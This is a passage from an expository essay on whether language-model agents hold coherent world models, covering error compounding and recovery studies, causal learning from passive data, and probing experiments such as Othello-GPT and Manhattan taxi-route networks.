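
Agents therefore do much better than a constant hazard implies on tasks well beyond their horizon, but worse on short tasks, which matters when an error would do serious harm. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds under a constant hazard, but only up to about 3 seconds under the Weibull with *k* = 0.6. A log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull does. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99 per cent reliability. He also notes that *k* has hardly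 changed as models have improved. Newer models have a lower hazard throughout a task, but their success rate still falls faster than humans' does.

The falling hazard and the rising error rate in the running-sum task can both be true, because METR's data combine many kinds of task. If an agent is good at some kinds and bad at others, the kinds it is bad at will produce most of the early failures, and the long tasks it completes will mostly be of the kinds it is good at. The combined hazard would then fall even if the agent never became more reliable during any single task. So the Weibull result counts strongly against a single constant error rate, but it isn't direct evidence that agents correct themselves.

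### More than one right answer

The running sum and the Towers of Hanoi allow only one correct next answer, but most writing and programming tasks allow several. A programmer can choose different variable names or a different algorithm and still satisfy the specification. A defender of the formula can define *e* as the chance of leaving the set of acceptable outputs, but that chance is much smaller than the chance of writing an unexpected word, and nobody can calculate it from a model's word-by-word accuracy.

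Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that the growth of errors depends on how strongly distant parts of the output are linked. He derives an upper limit on the accumulated error when each part depends mainly on its neighbours, which he thinks is typical of code, and a lower limit when every part depends on every other, as in long free-form writing. Periodic checking by a perfect external verifier would reduce this error. These theorems are about idealised tasks, and real software contains long-range dependencies, but the results show why a single *e* cannot describe all text.

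### How often agents recover

LeCun's argument depends most on its least plausible assumption, that models never recover from errors. A written token stays in the text, but later tokens can correct it. A model that has written "17 × 6 = 112" can correct the answer to 102 on the next line, and an agent that has edited the wrong file can restore it.

A model with two states shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent that is on track goes off track with probability *e* at each step, and that an agent that is off track gets back with probability *r*. If *x*ₙ is the chance of being on track after *n* steps, then

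*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*x*ₙ + *r*(1 − *x*ₙ).

In the long run the two flows balance, so that *ex* = *r*(1 − *x*), and the agent spends a share *r*/(*r* + *e*) of its time on track. With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this share is 91 per cent, and it stays there however long the task becomes. With no recovery (*r* = 0), the share is LeCun's (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as the task gets longer.

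But some errors cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. If one error in a hundred is of this kind, the chance of avoiding one still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly than if every error were permanent. With the same *e* and *r*, the agent has an even chance of avoiding such an error for about 7,600 steps. For long tasks, the rate of lasting errors therefore matters more than the overall error rate.

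Two studies of agents that operate computers measured recovery from errors, and their results appear to disagree. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents browsing the web, editing documents and working across applications. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52 per cent) without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78.

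Recovery rates varied considerably between models. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent, and a similar gap remained when Duan and colleagues compared the two on the same tasks. On a separate set of web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from 32.8 per cent. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 per cent of later errors of other types. Agents may be reusing repairs that worked, or some types of error may simply be easy to repair.

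Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much lower figures in *CUA-Recovery*. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long office workflows, identified the decision that had caused each failure, and recreated the state of the computer at that point or up to 25 steps later. The same agent then resumed the task with its earlier history but no warning that anything was wrong. It had three attempts at each task and needed only one success. GPT 5.5 did best, completing 25.5 per cent of the tasks when it resumed 20 steps after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7 per cent.

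Much of the difference comes from which errors the researchers chose. Duan and colleagues counted every error, including slips that the agent repaired at once. Hu and colleagues used only failed runs and defined the cause of failure as an action that the agent had not undone, which excluded errors that were easily repaired. Hu and colleagues also counted a recovery only if the agent completed the whole task, whereas Duan and colleagues counted one as soon as the agent corrected the error. Together the results suggest that agents quickly repair about half of their errors and rarely repair the rest. In the two-state model, this recovery would roughly halve the rate of lasting errors and so double the length of task that an agent can manage, but success rates would still decline as tasks got longer.

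Agents sometimes complete a task despite leaving errors unrepaired. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in which they repaired none of their errors, and 60.0 per cent of those in which they repaired all the errors that annotators found. When agents repaired only some of their errors, they completed 18.0 per cent, which was not measurably different from repairing none.

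The errors that agents fail to repair are mostly hard to see. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, 57.3 per cent of the original errors were mistakes of planning or perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year, which triggers no error message. The median delay before the mistake became evident was 17 steps, and 60 per cent of the mistakes that became evident did so only at the last step. To catch them earlier, an agent would need an expectation of what correct results look like, so a missing world model would do harm here. But many agents also noted that something was wrong and left it uncorrected, so runs in which the agent recognised the problem succeeded only slightly more often than runs in which it did not (15.6 against 12.2 per cent, averaged over the six agents).

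Training can improve recovery without any change to the autoregressive design. Hu and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. The model then recognised 35.2 per cent of the errors in its own failed runs, up from 19.9 per cent. Training on a similar amount of error-free work raised the share only to 23.6 per cent. Complete recovery remained rare. It rose from 1.2 to 4.7 per cent when the model resumed immediately after the error, and stayed at zero when it resumed 20 or more steps later.

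### A different flaw in next-token training

LeCun's formula concerns errors that a model makes while generating text. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described a failure that arises earlier, in training. They gave networks a map in which several paths lead outwards from a central point, and asked for the path from the centre to a particular end point. Only the first move requires looking ahead. After that, the path doesn't fork, so each point follows from the one before.

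During training, a network predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in view, so it can learn to predict every later point by following the line on the map. The remaining training signal is too weak to teach it how to choose the first move. In the test, it picked a path at random, so with five paths it was right about one time in five.

This failure happens at the first step, before any errors have accumulated, so a lower error rate on the later steps would not help. Voting would not help either, because the votes would split evenly among the paths. Networks that learned to write the path backwards, from the end point to the centre, solved the task because no step then required a guess. The result supports a narrower criticism than LeCun's: training on the next token can fail to teach planning in some tasks, even when the network can represent the solution.

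### Compounding in LeCun's own planner

LeCun's alternative also works step by step. To look several actions ahead, his planner has to feed each predicted state back into the world model. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of size ε, and that each application of the model multiplies existing errors by a factor *L*. After *n* steps the error can reach

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

The total never exceeds 10ε if *L* is 0.9, but it can exceed 1,100ε after 50 steps if *L* is 1.1. In the second case, the imagined outcome may bear little relation to the real one.

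Designers of such planners have good ways to limit how much errors compound. The system can carry out only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again from there. It can also plan in coarse stages, as in LeCun's example of the trip to Paris, so that each chain of predictions is short. A language-model agent can do both, by reading the output of each command before writing the next and by dividing its task into subgoals. LeCun's planner may still turn out to make smaller errors than a language model on video or sensor data, but those errors would also compound.

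## Can a system trained on recorded text learn what actions cause?

Compounding errors affect how a model uses what it has learned. Two older objections concern what it can learn at all. One is that text contains only descriptions of the world. The other is that a record of what happened, however long, does not reveal what caused what.

### What text leaves out

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case that text is not enough, using a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented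 and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send stock praise it has seen before, because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send.

Bender and Koller use the story to claim that nothing connects the octopus's word "coconut" to coconuts. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them, which involves something outside language, so it is hard to see how a system that has only seen text could learn meaning. They also predict that such a system's replies will eventually go wrong, and this prediction matters more for an argument about danger. Their reason is that people always have new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that learned general rules would not have to, and a library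 contains far more about ropes, levers and bears than two people's chat does. Although Bender and Koller answer that the quantity of text is irrelevant to their principle, it does matter to the prediction. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots give sensible answers to such questions, although most have had training beyond plain text.

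Bender and Koller also accept that other data, such as photographs paired with text, could teach a model some meaning. They argue that a model that has seen only Java code could not work out what a program will output, but concede that unit tests, which list inputs with their expected outputs, would provide partial grounding if the model could recognise them as tests. This concession applies to much of what agents do now, because a command, the file it changes and the error message it produces can all be text. A written record of them therefore leaves out far less than a written description of a coconut does.

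LeCun puts the gap between text and the world into numbers. A typical language model trains on 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about 3 bytes each, which makes

3 × 10¹³ × 3 = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly 1 byte per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The child has taken in slightly more data than the model, even though a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's training text.

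LeCun's arithmetic is right, but raw bytes do not measure usable information. By his count, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, about as much as all the Wikipedia text in the Pile, a well-known training dataset. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) puts that text at over 6 GiB. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas people write encyclopedias to pass on what they have found out. Children born blind receive almost none of the bytes LeCun counts, yet they still learn how physical objects behave, with the help of touch and hearing. LeCun's own design, JEPA, is based on the assumption that much of the visual stream is useless. One JEPA model has trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's total, yet LeCun says that current robots come nowhere close to matching a ten-year-old at clearing a table.

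A narrower objection remains, which is that text may underrepresent common knowledge. People seldom write down facts that everybody knows, such as how many legs a dog has.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. An example from Zečević and colleagues shows how answers can differ between levels. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because rich countries have more of both. Suppose half of all countries are rich. A rich country has an even chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, an even chance of having many laureates. Poor countries do neither.

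- Association, P(*y* | *x*): what share of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates? One half, because all of them are rich.
- Intervention, P(*y* | do(*x*)): if somebody sent chocolate to countries chosen at random, what share of them would have many laureates? One quarter, the same as for all countries, because chocolate has no effect.
- Counterfactual: would a country that has both still have had many laureates if it had eaten little chocolate? Yes, with certainty.

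The same records could come from a world in which eating chocolate causes countries to have more laureates. Suppose that eating a lot of it gives a country a one-half chance of having many laureates, and eating little gives it a one-sixth chance. The statistics on chocolate and laureates would be the same, but in this world sending chocolate would raise the share of countries with many laureates to one half. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that, in general, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions without causal assumptions. Agents need to know those effects, and another theorem links adapting to changed environments with causal knowledge.

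Pearl (2018) concluded that systems that learn only associations cannot perform seven tasks of causal reasoning. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to language models, which they say learn correlations from passive, static text. They also concede that a world model trained on passive data may learn spurious correlations. The objection is therefore a weaker reason to replace language models with JEPA, since JEPA models trained on recorded video also learn passively.

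### The two doors

A passive learner can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example. A prize is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2. The training records show an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box, but they do not show how the expert knows.

From these records a model learns that the expert opens each door half the time, and that the prize is always behind the door that opens. Now the model has to choose. It has no information, so it picks door 1 at random. If it then reads its own choice as it would read the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

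P(prize at 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain that it has found the prize. The true chance is one half, because its choice had no connection with the prize's location:

P(prize at 1 | do(opens 1)) = P(prize at 1) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion. Opening the door would correct it here, but weaker feedback might not. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's will take each pull as evidence that the machine it pulled is the best one, which multiplies that machine's odds against any other by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so they double every time the model plays the machine and loses.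 In one sample run, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won 5 times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it no longer applied the factor of 6 and mostly settled on the best machine.

Something similar can happen in text. An engineer writes "the disk is full" after reading a server's log. A model trained on such messages may write the same sentence without having seen any log, and then continue as if someone had checked.

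The delusion arises only when the expert relied on information that the input doesn't show. If the input shows it, the model gets the same answer whether it treats a choice as evidence or as an intervention, and Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains. Where information is hidden, their remedy is to let the model act during training and then show it what the expert would have done at that point. Recordings don't allow this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and more recordings of the same kind would not solve it.

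### Learning from other people's experiments

Many texts describe interventions. A laboratory report or a debugging log records what somebody changed and what happened next. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

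Lampinen and colleagues tested what a network can learn passively from recordings of another agent's experiments. Their environment had five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and measured the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the measurements to choose the best action. The network learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without acting itself. In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in graphs where D was the strongest influence on E.

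The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen together.

This is consistent with the example of the doors. Lampinen and colleagues' expert learned the graph by experimenting, and the recordings contained those experiments, so the expert did not act on knowledge that was missing from the recordings. How well passive text teaches causal strategies should therefore depend on whether writers record the reasons for what they do.

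Explanations can help a language model work out what causes what. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, a game in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Its four worked examples covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could work out by experimenting when the third property earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. Pearl had objected that learning systems of this kind make "no reference to the world outside the data", and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations can provide such a reference. But the causal graphs they tested were small and contained no loops, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

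### Reciting causes or working them out

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when their training text states the relevant causal facts, which makes them "causal parrots". A model might know that altitude lowers temperature, for example, because it read this in Wikipedia rather than because it inferred it from measurements. This would be consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since the training text would supply the causal assumptions that the theorem requires.

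Testing the conjecture fully would require tracing each answer to the training data, so Zečević and colleagues tested performance instead. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45 per cent and GPT-4 scored 100 per cent. They suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on their published questions. But when given a few worked examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered every question in another set, which included chains of invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Its training data cannot have included facts about Quabs, but may well have included arguments of the same form.

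Researchers now generate causal systems at random so that models can't answer by reciting known facts. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put agents in an imaginary laboratory where hidden equations link a crystal's properties to its resonance frequency. Each agent had to predict the frequency of a new crystal and produce a causal graph showing which properties affected which. With six variables and only recorded measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its graph scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that it found every link and invented none. When it could also run experiments, its graph improved to 0.80, while its accuracy fell to 80 per cent. The model could therefore predict accurately without identifying the right causes, and running experiments helped it to identify them. Ready-made records of good experiments did not have the same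 benefit. On four-variable problems, they raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 90 per cent but made its graphs worse.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harder test. An agent has 15 experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, that has about 25 controls. The names are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so textbook knowledge is an unreliable guide. GPT-6 Astra found a fix and gave an adequate causal explanation in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in less than 4 per cent, although it did very well when the researchers told it which causal question to answer.

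In one group of these systems, the recorded correlation is the reverse of the causal effect, so an agent that trusts it will turn the control in the wrong direction. This group directly tests Pearl's objection. Astra fixed 56 per cent of these systems and Opus 38 per cent, though Astra's figure comes from only six systems with three attempts each. Evidently, these agents do not always rely on correlation alone. But they rarely succeeded when a system had two independent faults. Astra fixed 6 per cent of those systems, Opus 2 per cent and Sol none.

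Conventional statistical methods can still outperform language models. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a classical algorithm scored 42.7 per cent at recovering causal links, compared with 31.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9 for GPT-5.4. Random graphs scored 23.6, high enough that Deb and colleagues treat the results more as a check on their benchmark than as an assessment of the models. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) recommends that language models help with the workflow and leave causal conclusions to data, formal algorithms and human experts.

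A model that only parrots its training text could still be a capable agent in a familiar environment. If it has read that deleting a database makes its contents unavailable, it can act on that without testing it. The parrot critique is strongest when an agent faces a system that nobody has described.

### Agents that act during training

The models in Zečević and colleagues' first tests had learned mainly from recorded text. The agents that companies now sell have also learned from using tools during reinforcement learning. The actions they take during this training are interventions in Pearl's sense, and they are chosen by the model rather than by an expert with knowledge hidden from it.

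In the two-door example, a model rewarded for finding the prize wins half the time with either door, so training doesn't teach it to favour one or to be confident in its choice. If there is also a window that shows where the prize is, the expert never looks through it, because the expert already knows. A model that only imitates the expert learns not to look either. But a model that tries looking through the window during reinforcement learning can win every time, so training makes it look more often.

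However, the reward trains the model to choose actions that succeed and doesn't directly train it to predict their results. For example, an agent may learn to look through the window without being able to predict what would happen if it broke the glass. It also practices only in the environments that developers provide.

How much reinforcement learning improves causal understanding is still uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues expected active training to produce more robust strategies, but did not test this. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning did not follow their own earlier mistakes. This is encouraging, because following them would resemble the delusion in the doors example. In CausaLab, Qwen3.5 generally made fewer errors in its causal graphs when it reasoned before answering, but it also used more computation. The agents in ACED differ in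 size, data and training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Alaswad and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in a new game. Reinforcement-learning agents won about 79 per cent of the time and language models 11 per cent. But the reinforcement-learning agents had practised the game and could read its exact state, while the language models worked from text, so we cannot attribute the gap to practice alone. A cleaner experiment would train a copy of a pretrained language model by reinforcement learning on tool use, then give the original and the copy the same randomly generated causal systems to investigate.

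## Do small sequence models learn a coherent model of a game or a map?

Nobody can write down the complete state of the world that an email or a news article describes, so it is hard to check whether a large language model keeps track of it. Board games and street maps are easier to check, because a short program can compute the true state after every move. Researchers therefore train small networks only on lists of moves, then compare what the networks have learned with the actual game or map.

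### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change the colour of many discs, so a list of moves does not directly show what colour each disc is now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on such lists. Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model based on probes. The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can choose (the four central squares are occupied from the start). It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. It learned to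 predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.

In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Another copy, trained on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

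The team then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. Slightly more complex probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent in the best layer. On an untrained network, the more complex probes were wrong about a quarter of squares, so the probes alone could not account for the low error rate.

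To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe read the square as black. They then let the network finish its prediction, compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted both missing and wrong moves as errors. The edited network made 0.12 errors per position on average, while the unedited network's predictions, compared with the same altered boards, contained 2.68. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network cannot have memorised the legal moves. Errors on those boards averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

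Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent, so the label on every disc switches after each move. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding one fixed direction to its activity in each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

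Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics. The network tracks the state of the board, which its training data never showed, and its predictions depend on that state. The result doesn't seem peculiar to one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned very similar features of the board.

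Li and colleagues took the idea of studying games from work on chess by Toshniwal and others, whose models learned to predict legal moves from transcripts and behaved as if they tracked the board. Toshniwal's team did not look inside the networks for a representation of the board. In 2024, Karvonen looked for one in chess-playing language models.

### A model or a bundle of rules?

Karvonen also contributed to the best-known challenge to the Othello result, a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Nikankin and others published a similar analysis of arithmetic in language models the same year. In a 2025 paper on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues cite both as evidence that networks use "bags of heuristics" instead of the coherent world model one might expect.

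A heuristic bundle is a set of many local rules that together give mostly right answers. To add 56 and 27, for example, a network could combine a rule that puts the sum from 78 to 87 with one that makes the last digit 3. Only 83 satisfies both. The network would get the right answer without carrying a digit, but it might fail on longer numbers that its rules don't cover.

In Othello, a local rule might be that C3 is a legal move if it is empty, D3 holds an opposing disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. There are 960 such rules, counting every square, direction and length of line. A network that applied all of them to the correct board would predict every legal move and no illegal ones, so it would have an exact model of which moves are legal even though each rule is local. Evidence that a network uses local rules therefore does not show that it lacks a world model. It lacks one if its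 rules have gaps, or if different rules rely on inconsistent versions of the board.

Othello-GPT appears to combine an internal board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had the whole board right and which first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves often came first, which would not happen if the network always worked them out from the board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, leaving 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough guess early and refines it with the board.

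### Two tests for a coherent state

If a network can mix a model with shortcuts, researchers need to measure how coherent the mixture is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for worlds that are deterministic finite automata, which have a finite set of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and the move.

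The four-room building is one of these. Suppose the robot's journeys start in the post room and the records contain only moves through doors. The legal moves are then east and south from the post room, west and south from the office, and north from the kitchen or the lab.

A network could get a perfect score on the usual test, which checks whether its top prediction is a legal move, by tracking only whether the robot is in the northern or the southern pair of rooms. It would predict "south" in the northern rooms and "north" in the southern ones, which are always legal moves there. But it would not distinguish the post room from the office, or the kitchen from the lab.

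The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, suggests a better test. It implies that any two different states (in an automaton with no redundant ones) differ in at least one sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The kitchen and the lab both allow "north", so a test of single moves can't separate them. But "north, east" is legal only from the kitchen, and "north, west" only from the lab. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

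- **Compression.** Two histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. "East, south" and "south, north, east, south" both end in the lab, so the network should allow exactly the same moves after either.
- **Distinction.** The network must tell apart two histories that reach different states. "East, south" ends in the lab and "south" in the kitchen, so it should allow "north, west" after the first and reject it after the second.

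A network counts as allowing a move if it gives that move a probability above 1 per cent. The compression score is the share of cases in which the network allows the same continuations after both histories. Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing sequences that the network treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the sequences the network treats as distinguishing that truly are. The imaginary network above would pass the compression test, but its recall for the kitchen and the lab would be zero.

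### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the model that MIT described as giving nearly perfect directions without an accurate map. They built its training data from records of where New York taxi rides began and ended, and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns between them as compass directions.

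They prepared three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest path for each ride. The second contained shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, which wander through the city. All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of points at least 96 per cent of the time, and the first found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of pairs. The other scores, where 1 is perfect, were as follows:

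| Training routes | First choice is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks did very well on the older tests in the second and third columns and badly on the new ones. A probe could recover the taxi's location from the networks' activity, but they usually allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection.

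The team also drew the map that a network's routes implied. Their program used real streets where possible and added an imaginary street only when a route required one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map was full of streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, the team inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network was not simply using the right map and making occasional mistakes.

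To test whether such faults matter in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced the turn a network chose while generating a route with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 8 per cent. Training routes averaged about 38 turns, and at the 1 per cent rate the chance of making 38 turns without a detour is 0.99³⁸, or 68 per cent, which is close to the share of routes that were valid. The network therefore seems to have failed after almost any detour.

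Sceptics expect this kind of failure from a system without a world model, since its good results depended on conditions staying the same. But the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when each turn had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced, even though its map looked so strange and it failed half of the compression tests. The compression test is strict, because a single difference in any sampled continuation counts as complete failure, and the same network got a perfect score when the test compared only the next turn. An agent can evidently cope with many obstacles even when its world model is inconsistent in places.

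### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network might have a model that works for its original task but be unable to use it for anything else. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test meant to detect this by examining how networks learn new tasks. Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravity explained those orbits and also applied to new problems.

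The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A separate program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems it returned

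*F* ∝ (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂),

and for another it returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple statistical method that had direct access to the masses and distances, they recovered Newton's law every time.

These formulas describe the network's answers, and the network need not contain anything resembling them. They show that its answers did not follow any simple law across samples. One possible objection to the experiment is that a planet's mass has practically no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained almost no information about one of the quantities in Newton's formula. A network could have learned exactly how gravity accelerates planets and still be unable to predict the force.

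Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this. Before searching for a formula, they gave the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, which is enough to work out the unknown constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That version produced the formula *F* ∝ *m*₁ / e^*r*, which is still wrong, although the force does increase with mass and decrease with distance.

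On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning the game had not helped. The trained network tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, which suggests that it had kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict moves.

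Yet the same training helped a great deal when the new task was a more natural question about the board. When the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that had not. The training may help less in the inductive-bias test because the labels there are random, so a network has to treat two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated, whereas counting discs requires only rough information about each square.

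### Data, scale and training objective

Varied training data made the largest difference in these experiments. Li and colleagues had trained one network on random Othello games and another on championship games. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, the random-game network had a compression score of 0.98 and the championship network had a score of zero. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with another legal one, the random-game network still completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed only 5 per cent. Expert players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so the championship network had seen a much narrower range of positions. It had also seen only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the random-game network, so the Othello result does not show how much of the difference came from variety and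 how much from quantity.

The effects of scale and of the kind of training data are somewhat easier to separate in the taxi networks. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic had about 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest paths, and about 14 times as much training data. Yet its compression score was no better (0.05 against 0.10), and it coped worse with detours. The random-walk network was the same size as the traffic network and had less than three times as much data, but it did far better on both compression and detours. Here, more data of the same narrow kind did not help, but training on routes that included odd turns did. However, the researchers did not design these comparisons to test scale, and they did not vary size and data separately.

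A change in the training objective has so far had a smaller effect. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe that next-token training does little to make a network treat two histories alike unless they have the same next token. Training it to predict several tokens ahead makes it represent histories that lead to the same future more similarly, but can also teach it false shortcuts. In a toy example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, a model trained to predict two steps ahead gave more weight to going from A to D, a step in neither route.

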